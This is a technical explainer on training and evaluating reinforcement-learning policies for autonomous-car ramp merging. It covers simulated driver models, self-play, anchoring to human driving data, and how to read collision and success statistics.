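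These shares are only a rough guide for a simulator. They come from a single ramp, which Wang and colleagues chose partly because its drivers behaved in such varied ways. The "courteous" share also includes drivers who never had a chance to pass. And because the merging drivers chose when to merge, the people they tried to merge ahead of were probably more willing than average to let them in. Still, a simulator in which everyone yields, or no one does, is clearly unlike this ramp.

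### Recorded traffic

One way to get realistic drivers is to replay recordings of them. Triest, Villaflor and Dolan did this in *Learning Highway Ramp Merging Via Reinforcement Learning with Temporally-Extended Actions* (2020), using 402 merges from rush-hour recordings of Interstate 80 and US Highway 101. In each merge, they replaced the merging driver with the self-driving car and let the other cars follow their recorded paths. They held back 127 of the merges for testing.

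Triest and colleagues trained two kinds of policy. The self-driving car earned 10 points for getting 50 m past the merge point, lost 10 for a collision and earned 0.05 for each metre of progress. One policy adjusted the acceleration directly, five times a second, and collided in 60.0% of tests. The other chose once a second which car to follow, and a simple controller then steered towards a point 4 m behind that car. Following a car on the main road meant merging behind it, so this policy was in effect choosing a gap. It collided in 4.2% of tests. A rule-based method from a 2007 robot-car competition collided in 12.9%, and a method that estimates whether the other driver intends to yield collided in 9.9%.

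Triest and colleagues tested all four methods on the same recordings, so the traffic can't explain the difference between them. The figures probably overstate the trained policies' performance a little, because the researchers picked each policy's settings by its results on the test merges.

Replay reproduces the gaps, speeds and hesitations of real traffic, and its drivers don't all follow one formula. But, as in the earlier tests with recordings, the drivers can't react, so a policy trained this way can't learn that edging forward can make someone slow down.

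The policy may also learn to rely on room that a recorded driver made for another car. A penalty for the lag car's braking serves no purpose, since a recorded driver brakes just as hard whatever the ego car does.

### Drivers with a cooperation level

To learn to negotiate, the ego car needs simulated drivers who respond to it. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, gave each IDM driver a cooperation level *c* between 0 and 1. The driver compares the time the ego car needs to reach the merge point with the time he needs himself, assuming that both hold their speeds. He makes room if

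$$T_{\text{ego}} < c\,T_{\text{driver}}$$

When a simulated driver yields, they treat the ego car as if it were already ahead of them and follow it using the usual formula. Otherwise, they ignore it until it has passed the merge point. Drivers with a cooperation level of 1 yield whenever the ego car would reach the merge point first. At 0.5, they yield only if the ego car would get there in less than half the time they would take, and at 0 they never yield.

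Suppose a driver is six seconds from the merge point. If the ego car is four seconds away, he yields if his level is above 0.67. If the ego car approaches faster and is only three seconds away at that moment, he yields if his level is above 0.5. Bouton and colleagues drew the levels evenly between 0 and 1, so in this example the faster approach raises the share of drivers who yield from a third to a half, and the ego car can learn to get more drivers to yield by arriving sooner.

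The traffic in the tests was slow and dense, with 10 to 14 cars travelling at around 5 m/s on a 150 m lane. Some gaps were under 2 m, too short to enter unless another driver made room. The reward was 1 for getting 50 m past the merge point and −1 for a collision.

When Bouton and colleagues trained a car directly in this traffic, it learned to stand still on the ramp. Standing still scores zero, and a car early in training would score worse on average by trying to merge, because it would usually fail. They could have added a reward for moving forward, but they wanted to avoid tuning another weight. Instead, they began training with 5 to 12 cars on the road and gradually increased the density. The car then learned to slow down as it approached and to merge ahead of drivers who made room.

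The ego car can't observe a cooperation level, so Bouton and colleagues had it estimate the probability θ that a driver is cooperative. At each step, the program predicts where the driver would be if his level were 1 and if it were 0, then compares both predictions with what he did:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{P_1\,\theta}{P_1\,\theta + P_0\,(1-\theta)}$$

*P*₁ and *P*₀ are the probabilities of the observed movement for a cooperative and an uncooperative driver, respectively. The program allows for random errors of about 1 m in predicted position and 1 m/s in predicted speed. Suppose a cooperative driver would slow by 1 m/s in each half-second step and an uncooperative one would keep a constant speed. If the driver slows this way for three steps, θ rises from 50% to just over 80%. Without this allowance for errors, one step would be enough to identify the type of driver, because the simulated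 drivers follow their formula exactly.

In 1,000 test merges per policy, the car that received only positions and speeds collided in 2%. The car that also received the estimates collided in about 0.6%, as did one that was given the true levels. The estimates therefore prevented roughly 14 collisions per 1,000 merges, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Bouton and colleagues also tested planners that simulate many possible futures before each action, using different assumptions about the other drivers. The planner that assumed everyone would cooperate merged fastest, while the one that assumed nobody would was the slowest and most often failed to merge within 50 seconds. Both collided far more than 1% of the time, so assuming that nobody would cooperate didn't make the car safe. A planner that knew the other drivers' true levels of cooperation never collided, but it ran out of time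 more often than the trained policies did. On average, the trained policies were almost as fast as the fastest planner.

In all these tests, the drivers followed the same formula that the ego car used to interpret them. People may slow down for many other reasons, such as a queue ahead, which the program could mistake for courtesy. Triest and colleagues gave similar estimates to the policy that collided in 60% of their tests, but these were unlikely to help because recorded drivers never slow down for the ego car.

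### Mixing cooperative and uncooperative drivers

Hu and colleagues trained a car in two stages. In the first, the cars on the main road never made room for a merging car. In the second, the ego car drove among copies of its own policy, each with a random degree of cooperativeness. To show the effect of training only among drivers who never yield, the researchers tested the policies from both stages in 100 scenes with drivers like those in the second.

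The policy from the first stage always gave way when merging. It succeeded in 93% of scenes, but only 64% of scenes had no penalty for any car, such as a penalty for making another car brake hard. The ego car held up the cars behind it by waiting for main-road traffic. The policy from the second stage succeeded in every scene, and 95% of scenes were free of penalties. The average speed in penalty-free scenes rose from 13.8 to 17.5 m/s.

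The unyielding drivers were still useful in the first stage of training. A car that trained in the mixture from the start, for the same total number of episodes, succeeded in only 77% of scenes. However, the comparison is biased towards the final policy because the other cars in the tests were copies of it.

When the ego car was only slightly ahead of a main-road car, the final policy made it slow down and merge behind. When it was further ahead, it accelerated, held its speed briefly while the other driver began to slow, and then accelerated again to merge first.

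Hu and colleagues' method of making some drivers more cooperative than others is less convincing. They gave the least cooperative type a reward of 5 for getting through the merge and the most cooperative a reward of 20, reasoning that discounting makes a car with a small reward hurry. But discounting shrinks both rewards by the same percentage, so the car with the larger reward loses more by waiting. With the merging car's collision penalty of 5, the break-even formula implies that the most cooperative type should accept 1.6 times as much crash risk as the least cooperative to save the same time.

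In the scene where Hu and colleagues varied the driver type, the cars they labelled cooperative did take longer to merge, so something else in the training probably caused the difference. Anyone who varies simulated drivers by changing their rewards should check how those drivers behave before relying on the labels.

### Drivers who reason about the ego car

A driver with a cooperation level reacts to the ego car's arrival time but doesn't consider what the ego car expects him to do. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulates drivers who do consider this. The idea comes from experiments on how people play strategic games.

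- A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary obstacles.
- A level-1 driver assumes that the other driver is level 0 and picks the best response.
- A level-2 driver assumes that the other driver is level 1 and picks the best response.

In their simulation, the level-1 driver was cautious because it expected the other car to ignore its movements. The level-2 driver was aggressive because it expected the other car to be cautious. The drivers chose better actions more often than worse ones but didn't always choose the best.

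A planner controlled the ego car. It initially assigned equal probability to the other driver being level 1 or level 2, updated these probabilities as it observed the driver, and planned three seconds ahead. The car had to change lanes within an 80 m stretch, and its plan had to be at least 99% likely to keep the required distance. The reward depended only on the ego car's own progress along the road and into the new lane.

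The ego car merged ahead of the level-1 driver and behind the level-2 driver. The reward was the same in both runs, so the difference came from what the ego car had inferred about each driver. These are single examples with one other car, and Li and colleagues give no success rates. How drivers at each level behave also depends on how the designer defines level 0. If the level-0 driver stopped for everyone, a level-1 driver would have good reason to push ahead.

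### Learning about drivers from data

*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (Arbabi, Tavernini et al., 2023) uses neural networks to infer each driver's IDM parameters, such as desired speed and time gap, from the driver's recent movements. The networks also estimate how much attention the driver pays to the ego car. A planner uses these estimates to predict how the driver would respond to each manoeuvre. The networks learned from drivers in a traffic simulator rather than from people.

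The ego car earned 5 points for completing a merge and lost 0.3 for each decision before that. It lost 5 points for making another driver brake harder than 4 m/s², and 10 for getting too close in front of the lag car. The program had no rule for when to merge ahead or behind.

Arbabi and colleagues tried the planner from one starting position against three versions of the same driver:

- When the driver was normal, the ego car expected him to yield, merged ahead of him and finished after 11.9 seconds.
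- When he was aggressive, the ego car accelerated at first, then let him pass and merged behind after 12.9 seconds.
- When he was normal for three seconds and then turned aggressive, the ego car gave up its attempt to merge ahead and braked to a stop near the end of the merging zone.

In the second case, the planner waited, which delayed the car by only one second. In the third, it avoided a dangerous merge by stopping, but on a motorway the car would then have to get back up to speed.

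Arbabi and colleagues also tested a planner that assumed every driver was normal. It broke the safety limits more often than the other planners, and letting it simulate more futures eventually lowered its reward. The extra computation doesn't correct the wrong assumption, and may make the planner better at finding manoeuvres that work only if every driver is normal.

The networks' training data contained no near-collisions, so they predicted badly in dangerous situations. The planner could therefore rate a risky manoeuvre as safe, and Arbabi and colleagues relied on the 10-point penalty to keep the ego car away from such situations. The planner was also slow, taking roughly 30 seconds per decision in their examples because it simulated 150 futures at about 0.2 seconds each.

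Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, fixed the form of the driver model and estimated only each driver's cooperation level, a single number from Bouton and colleagues' model. The ego car started in front of the lag car, and the two cars' speeds would bring them to the merge point at the same time. They ran 250 tests with a fully cooperative driver and 250 with a fully uncooperative one. The next table gives the share of tests in which the two cars came within 15 m of each other, which Kruse and colleagues counted as hard braking.

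| What the planner assumed | Cooperative driver | Uncooperative driver |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated the driver's level | 0% | 0% |
| Driver never yields | 0% | 0% |
| Driver always yields | 0.4% | 65.2% |

The planner that assumed nobody yields merged faster than the one that assumed everyone yields, even when the driver was cooperative. It didn't rely on the driver to slow down, so the ego car accelerated to get clear of him. With the planner that assumed everyone yields, the ego car didn't hurry, and it reached the merge point at the same time as an uncooperative driver.

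The same assumption, that other drivers won't help, made Bouton and colleagues' planner the slowest in their tests, probably because their car often faced gaps that it couldn't enter without help. Kruse and colleagues' ego car started ahead and had a gap to accelerate into. A car that expects no help will hurry if it can get in front and wait if it can't, so the start offset influences how the assumption affects its driving.

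Kruse and colleagues found that always assuming the lowest cooperation level was just as safe as estimating the level, so their results don't show that the estimate is worth making. It would matter more in dense traffic, where a car that expects no cooperation may never merge.

### Randomising the traffic

A designer can also vary simulated drivers without knowing exactly how people drive. Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, reused the ramp and reward function from the 2019 study by Lin and colleagues, but with slower traffic. They gave each IDM driver random values for five parameters, including a time gap between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds and a maximum speed between 7.3 and 9.3 m/s. Values near the middle of each range were the most common.

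They trained one car in this traffic, one in ordinary IDM traffic, and one in LimSim, a more detailed simulator in which nearby cars plan their own paths. They then tested each car 1,000 times in all three kinds of traffic. The table shows the share of tests without a collision.

| Tested in | Trained in ordinary IDM traffic | Trained in LimSim | Trained in randomised traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IDM traffic | 98.5% | 76.4% | 91.6% |
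| LimSim | 95.2% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Randomised traffic | 56.0% | 66.7% | 99.3% |

The differences are largest in the bottom row, where one car is in familiar traffic and the other two are not. LimSim allows a fairer comparison of the two cars that never trained there. Randomisation cut their collision rate from 4.8% to 1.8%, and from 8.1% to 1.8% in heavier LimSim traffic. Training in LimSim took more than three times as long and did not prepare the car for other traffic. More detailed simulated drivers are therefore not necessarily better for training, and Lin, Xie and Liu recommend keeping them for tests.

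Randomisation also had drawbacks. In ordinary IDM traffic, the car trained in randomised traffic collided in 8.4% of tests, compared with 1.5% for the car trained in ordinary IDM traffic. In LimSim, it collided least but had the lowest average reward of the three. It may have driven less smoothly or stopped more often, which would not affect Lin, Xie and Liu's success rate because that measures only whether an episode ended without a collision.

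Maximum speed was the most important parameter to vary. When Lin, Xie and Liu randomised the other four but gave every driver the same maximum speed, the success rate in fully randomised traffic fell from 99.3% to 65.0%. Fixing any one of the others instead lowered it to 92.5% at worst. This fits the earlier examples, in which a difference of a few metres per second between two cars was enough to change which arrived first.

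None of the five parameters determines whether a driver makes room for a car that is still on the ramp. A designer who wants to vary that behavior would also have to vary something like the cooperation level. Researchers can't get the range for that level directly from Wang and colleagues' ramp data, because the observations began when the merging car's wheel crossed the line, and most of the negotiation that the cooperation level describes is over by then. They would need to measure how real drivers respond while the other car is still approaching.

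## Training against copies of the same policy

Instead of designing the simulated drivers, a researcher can let the policy drive the other cars too. This method, called self-play, produced the strongest programs for chess and Go. Hu and colleagues used a form of it when they trained their car among copies of its own policy. In its simplest version it works like this:

1. A simulator places several cars on a road and gives each one a destination.
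2. The same network drives every car. Each car observes the traffic from its own position and collects its own reward.
3. After some driving, the training program updates the network using the experience of all the cars.
4. Every car switches to the updated network, and the process repeats.

At first the cars drive almost at random and crash constantly. As the policy improves, the traffic around each car improves too, so a trick that works only against bad drivers soon stops working.

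Two copies can also learn to negotiate without anyone programming them to. Suppose a car on the ramp and a car on the main road will reach the merge point together. If both go, they collide. Under Lin and colleagues' rewards, going first is worth 1 and waiting five seconds is worth 0.61, so going is better only if the other car goes less than about 20% of the time.

If ramp cars happen to start going more often than that, main-road cars do better by waiting. Ramp cars can then go safely, and they learn to go nearly every time. With different luck early in training, the main-road cars would go and the ramp cars would wait. These two conventions are the stable outcomes of Schester's game of chicken. Both give the two drivers a total of 1.61, so the reward function doesn't favour either, and nothing else in the training favours the one that traffic law requires.

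### A zipper merge

Tang (2020), in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, trained cars on a zipper merge, where some cars on the left need to move right while many on the right need to move left. Each scene had up to ten other cars, and cars started at no more than 5 m/s. The network received an image of the road from above and the positions, speeds and turn signals of the eight nearest cars. It chose the steering, the acceleration and whether to use the turn signal ten times a second.

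A car earned 100 points for reaching its destination and lost 500 for a collision or 250 for leaving the road. Smaller terms rewarded speed up to 15 m/s and penalised drifting from the lane centre, changing the steering angle and using the turn signal. Tang raised the collision penalty gradually from 100 to 500, as Knox and colleagues later suggested. The reward did not depend on who went first or how hard other drivers braked.

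Training had three stages, each with a different mix of traffic:

| Stage | Rule-based cars | Cars from stage 1 | Cars from stage 2 | Copies of the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | – | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The rule-based cars were IDM drivers that could also change lanes when they found a large enough gap. Also training against older policies stops the newest one from adapting only to itself. The next table gives the share of 250 test drives in which a car reached its destination, with the collision rate in brackets.

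| Car tested | Rule-based traffic | Half rule-based, half stage-1 cars | Stage-3 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 62.8% (0.8%) | – | – |
| Stage 1 | 94.8% (4.0%) | 77.2% (12.4%) | – |
| Stage 2 | 96.0% (3.6%) | 91.2% (4.4%) | – |
| Stage 3 | 93.2% (6.0%) | 94.8% (4.8%) | 98.2% (1.4%) |

Tang reports an improvement from 63% to 98%, but the two figures come from different cars in different traffic. Among rule-based drivers, ordinary reinforcement learning achieved nearly all of the gain, and self-play added no measurable improvement. The final car collided slightly more often in that traffic than the stage-1 car, though the difference (15 collisions against 10) could be chance.

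Self-play made a clearer difference in the mixed traffic. The stage-1 car had trained only with rule-based drivers, and it collided three times as often when half the traffic was copies of itself. As Tang warns, training among drivers who always yield makes a car aggressive, and two such cars would each drive as if the other would brake. The later policies, which had trained alongside such cars, collided in fewer than 5% of the same tests.

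The cars showed several behaviours that Tang had not programmed. One signalled, waited for the car beside it to accelerate, and then merged. Another accelerated past a car that was moving into the same space and merged ahead of it. A third braked hard to let an aggressive rule-based car go first. Signalling carries a small penalty, so the policy probably gained something by doing it, but single episodes can't show whether other cars responded to the signal.

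Most of the remaining collisions happened when the car in front stopped suddenly and the trained car braked too late. In another case, the trained car stopped in time, but the car behind ran into it.

### One policy with many driving styles

Tang's training covered about 278 hours of driving. Five years later, a team at Apple trained a policy on 9,500 years of driving, or 1.6 billion km, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator, Gigaflow, which runs 38,400 small worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. One network controls all the road users, from pedestrian-sized agents to large vehicles, and its training uses no recordings of human driving.

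Each car draws its own reward weights at random at the start of an episode. The main terms are:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision at speed *v* (in m/s) | −(*α* + 0.1*v*), with *α* between 0 and 3 |
| Leaving the road | between 0 and −3 |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | between 0 and −1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit, per time step | between 0 and −0.1 for each limit |

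Smaller terms concern lane position, direction, forward speed, reversing and time. The reward function has no courtesy term and no rule for merging. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call it minimalistic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) instead cites the function's nine individually tuned terms as an example of laborious reward engineering.

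The network receives its own car's weights as inputs, a technique called reward conditioning. If *α*ₖ is the weight on term *r*ₖ, training looks for a single policy π that does well on average over all the random weights:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_k \alpha_k\, r_k(t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, \alpha)$$

Here *oₜ* is what the car observes and *aₜ* is its action. The same network can learn to take chances when the collision weight is low and to keep its distance when it is high. After training, an engineer can change the driving style by changing the reward weights in its input, without retraining, as long as the new reward is within the trained range. This removes much of the disadvantage that learned policies have against planners.

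A car can't see the weights or destinations of the cars around it, so it has to cope with drivers whose style it doesn't know. To make traffic even less predictable, the simulator occasionally blinds up to 5% of drivers to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

The discount factor, 0.999 per 0.3-second step, also makes these cars more patient than many earlier ones, because a five-second delay reduces a reward by only 1.7%. At 20 m/s, a car with the highest collision weight should accept a crash risk of at most 0.3% to reach one waypoint five seconds sooner. With the lowest weight, the limit is still only 0.6%, because the penalty also depends on speed. Under Lin and colleagues' rewards, a car should have accepted a risk of almost 20% to save the same time.

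To test merging, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blocked all but one lane of a motorway and ran the scene 100 times at different points in training. The skill appeared slowly:

- After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed.
- After 1 billion, they avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got through.
- After 5 billion, cars began to merge across several lanes, though those starting furthest left usually failed.
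- After 100 billion, every car got through reliably without an incident.

Every car in this test used the same policy. The result shows that the copies can coordinate a difficult merge, but human drivers might not respond the same way. The test also counted getting past the blockage as a success, no matter how hard the other cars had to brake.

The best-known result is that the simulated cars drove over 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents on average. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, for reference, a figure of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. The two figures aren't comparable, because the researchers set every simulated car to drive cautiously, removed random disturbances to the cars' movement and made each car treat vehicles as slightly larger than they were. The average speed also works out to only about 20 km/h, so this was mostly slow town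 driving.

Tests with unfamiliar drivers are more informative. In Waymax, a simulator based on recorded scenes, the policy drove among IDM cars and had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. That judgement is their own, but even counting all 187, the collision rate is low for a policy that had never trained with IDM drivers.

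### A reproduction in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to build a similar system for their own city. They used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator. According to *Pictura* (2026), PufferDrive as released lacks several of Gigaflow's features. They added some of these themselves and trained on a detailed map with 436 km of lanes.

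Their cars drove much worse than Gigaflow's. On a standard set of routes in CARLA, another driving simulator, their better-studied network scored 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. In Waymax it collided in 2.2% of scenes, compared with 0.43%. But the network was a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500, on a different map and with somewhat different rewards. Given these differences, the gap shows only that self-play alone doesn't guarantee Gigaflow's results, not that those results were wrong.

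The most relevant test for merging put two cars on course to collide, one on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, which the researchers treated as a sign to give way. There were no collisions in 63 such scenes, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the car that gave way changed in only one scene, from the one on the main road to the one on the side road.

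The copies had therefore learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. Nearly every scene ended the same way twice, so the cars weren't choosing at random, even though the 59% is close to chance. Something other than priority, such as the approach speeds or the shape of the road, must have determined which car went first. The reward function had no penalty for failing to give way, partly because Sisask and colleagues had not found a general way for a program to detect this.

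They also tested cars that started in the wrong lane for a turn. Out of 128 cars, only one turned from the wrong lane. About 90% of the cars turning right changed lanes almost at once, but cars turning left waited until one to three seconds before the turn. A late lane change resembles a merge near the end of a ramp, because a car that finds no gap has little time to look for another. Waiting would be safe in training if the other copies made room at the last moment, but the study doesn't establish that this is why the cars learned to wait.

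Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too much on other vehicles to cooperate. In 11% of the 56 Waymax failures they examined, the trained car moved into another car's lane and that car hit it from the side or behind. In CARLA, the trained car sometimes pulled out to pass while another vehicle was approaching. Both stopped in time, but then neither moved out of the way.

The cars also learned to exploit a loophole of the kind that Knox and colleagues' checks are designed to detect. The simulator penalised crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others came from a difference between the two simulators' rules.

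Reward conditioning worked as intended. Pairs in which both cars had a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one car had a weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with an expected 19% of random pairs, because a careful driver can't avoid every collision with a reckless one.

Cars left the road more often when the penalty for doing so had a very low weight, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no further difference.

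### Why people may not fit in

Copies of a policy learn conventions from each other, and a convention that works among them may fail with people. If a policy learns that main-road cars wait, it will pull out in front of a human driver who expects it to yield. Cornelisse and colleagues call such habits "alien". They point out that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

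Collision rates among copies don't show how well a policy handles other kinds of drivers. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), self-play policies almost never collided with copies of themselves but did less well among drivers simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), even after very long training.

Discounting also rewards hurry, whereas most people only want to arrive on time. If all the copies hurry, hurrying becomes normal among them.

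One remedy is to add reward terms for the missing behaviour, as an April 2026 self-play study of highway traffic did for timely lane changes. But designers must notice each missing behaviour and write a formula for it, which is hard even for something as basic as giving way. *SHRED* (2026) also trains without human recordings, but gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards and ways of moving. Other researchers use human recordings to guide self-play.

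### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a network called an anchor to predict what a human driver would do in each situation. They used between ten minutes and 30 hours of driving from Waymo's public recordings. They then froze the anchor and trained a second network by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. A penalty discouraged the second network from departing from the anchor:

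$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}$$

Training minimizes 𝓛. The first term falls as the policy earns more reward, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For each observation *o*, τ is the anchor's probability of each action *a*, and π is the policy's. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. The average covers the situations the trained car gets into, including ones that no human driver in the recordings faced.

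Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a similar penalty with π and τ swapped. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that in some situation people wait 90% of the time and go 10% of the time:

| The policy goes | Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty | Chang and colleagues' penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of the time | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 90% of the time | 1.76 | 1.76 |
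| never | infinite | 0.11 |

Both versions discourage a car from pushing in where people usually wait. Cornelisse and colleagues' version also heavily penalises a car for ruling out something people sometimes do, so it should preserve more of the variety in how humans merge. Chang and colleagues' version allows more predictable merging, because a car can always choose the most common human action with little penalty.

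Cornelisse and colleagues trained their policies for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They then tested them in 10,000 new scenes, where the other road users followed their recorded paths.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the destination without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
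| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring the cars to 30 minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. A leading imitation method trained on 52 days of recordings had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. But the anchored cars also left the road more often, so their share of fully successful drives hardly changed.

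The collisions that remained were much milder. Without an anchor, 23.3% of the 213 at-fault collisions (about 50) changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which serious injury becomes much more likely. With an anchor, 2.0% of the 62 at-fault collisions (about one) did.

The anchored cars also took longer to finish a drive, averaging 64 time steps compared with 38 for the others. Cornelisse and colleagues judged from videos that the anchored cars kept longer following distances, yielded at junctions and avoided cutting in. A designer would want these changes in a merge policy, and they required no courtesy term in the reward.

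However, the test favours cautious cars. Recorded drivers never make room, so a policy that waits will do better among them whether or not people expect it to wait. Cars trained against recordings, without self-play, had even fewer at-fault collisions in this test, at 0.2–0.3%, but did worse than the anchored cars when driving among their own copies. *DriveZero*, from September 2026, found no consistent advantage from self-play.

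The "30 minutes" figure leaves out some of the human data, because the starting positions and destinations used in training also came from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Thirty minutes is only about 200 nine-second recordings, so a designer who wants human-like motorway merges would probably have to choose recordings that contain them. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

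Chang and colleagues used far more human data. Their anchor was a large model trained on Waymo's recordings, and it could see the whole scene while each car saw only its surroundings. Besides the KL penalty, each car received a reward for actions that the anchor considered likely:

$$r_{\text{humanlike}} = \log \tau(a \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the whole scene. An action that people take half the time scores −0.7, and one they take one time in a hundred scores −4.6. The score gives the car feedback at every step, long before it reaches its destination or crashes.

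On a standard measure of realism, the anchored policy scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. Its cars deviated from the real drivers' paths by an average of 4.1 m, compared with 12.7 m for plain self-play. It also ran about ten times as fast as the imitation models, which makes it practical as a simulated driver for testing other policies. With the anchor in place, Chang and colleagues could remove the reward for reaching a destination, which was one of the incentives to rush, without making the cars perform worse.

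## Testing a merge policy and adding a safety check

A policy that merges smoothly among the drivers it trained with may still fail among other drivers, or from starting positions that were rare in training. To check for this, a designer needs tests that change one condition at a time and record how each attempt ended.

### A grid of starting situations

Schester's test programme is a useful model. It combines 25 start offsets, in steps of 1 m when the cars are nearly level, with ten distances to the merge point, several gap sizes and three kinds of driver. But all the cars start at the same speed, and no driver tries to keep the ego car out. A fuller grid would vary both:

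| Condition | Values | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Start offset | 25 values from −20 to +20 m | where the policy switches between merging behind and merging ahead |
| Gap between main-road cars | 5, 10, 15, 25 and 50 m | whether the ego car can merge only if someone makes room |
| Ego car's speed relative to the traffic | −6, −3, 0 and +3 m/s | whether it copes with arriving slowly from the ramp |
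| Main-road drivers | always yield, hold their speed, speed up to close the gap, or a mixture | whether it depends on other drivers' help |

These values give 2,000 combinations. At 100 merges each, the test takes 200,000 merges, about ten times as many as Lin and colleagues used to test a policy.

The average crash rate over the grid isn't the crash rate to expect on the road, because the grid gives rare and common situations equal weight. To estimate the road rate *P*, the designer has to multiply the crash rate *p*ᵢ in each combination by the share *w*ᵢ of real merges that start that way:

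$$P = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

A crash rate of 20% in situations that make up one merge in 1,000 adds one crash in 5,000 merges.

For every attempt, the test should record whether the ego car collided, refused to merge, merged ahead or merged behind. Two measurements should accompany each outcome:

- How hard the lag car braked. Running the same scene without the ego car shows how much of that braking the ego car caused, since the lag car may have been slowing for a queue.
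- How long the merge took. Researchers usually average this over successful merges only, which can flatter a bad policy. In one test by Lubars, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging*, a learned policy took 23.8 seconds on average and a planner took 29.8. But the policy crashed in 85% of its attempts, so its average covers only the other 15%.

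### What a success rate hides

A success rate doesn't distinguish crashes from failures to proceed, although they have different causes and need different remedies. Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, compared several ways of crossing an intersection without traffic lights. In light traffic, a planner succeeded in 89.4% of episodes and a learned policy in 83.4%, but the learned policy had fewer collisions (5.9% against 10.5%). Its success rate was lower because it left the road or ran out of time in another 10.7% of episodes. The researchers count these two failures together, so their figures don't show how often the car simply waited.

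The difference can be larger on a ramp. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, tested a learned policy that avoided collisions in 97.3% of episodes but merged in only 59.3%, so in at least 38% of episodes it neither crashed nor merged. Readers need both figures, because the collision figure alone would make the car seem almost ready for use, and the success rate alone might suggest that it crashed in two attempts out of five.

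An episode can also count as both a success and a collision. Another car in the same study merged in 89.3% of episodes but avoided a collision in only 48.2%, so it must have both merged and collided in at least 41%. It probably reached the main road, which counted as a success, and crashed afterwards. A test report should therefore specify when an episode ends and put each episode in a single category.

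### What zero collisions proves

A policy with no collisions in its tests may still crash occasionally. If it crashes with probability *p* per merge, the probability of seeing no crash in *n* independent merges is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

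| Merges without a collision | Highest plausible crash rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 4,000 | 0.075%, or one in 1,300 |
| 19,000 | 0.016%, or one in 6,300 |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

Lin and colleagues' best policies had no collisions in roughly 19,000 test merges, a strong result for a simulation study. The true crash rate could still be as high as one in 6,300 merges. If 1,000 cars merged twice a day at that rate, one of them would crash about every three days. A single collision in the tests would have raised the upper limit to about one in 4,000.

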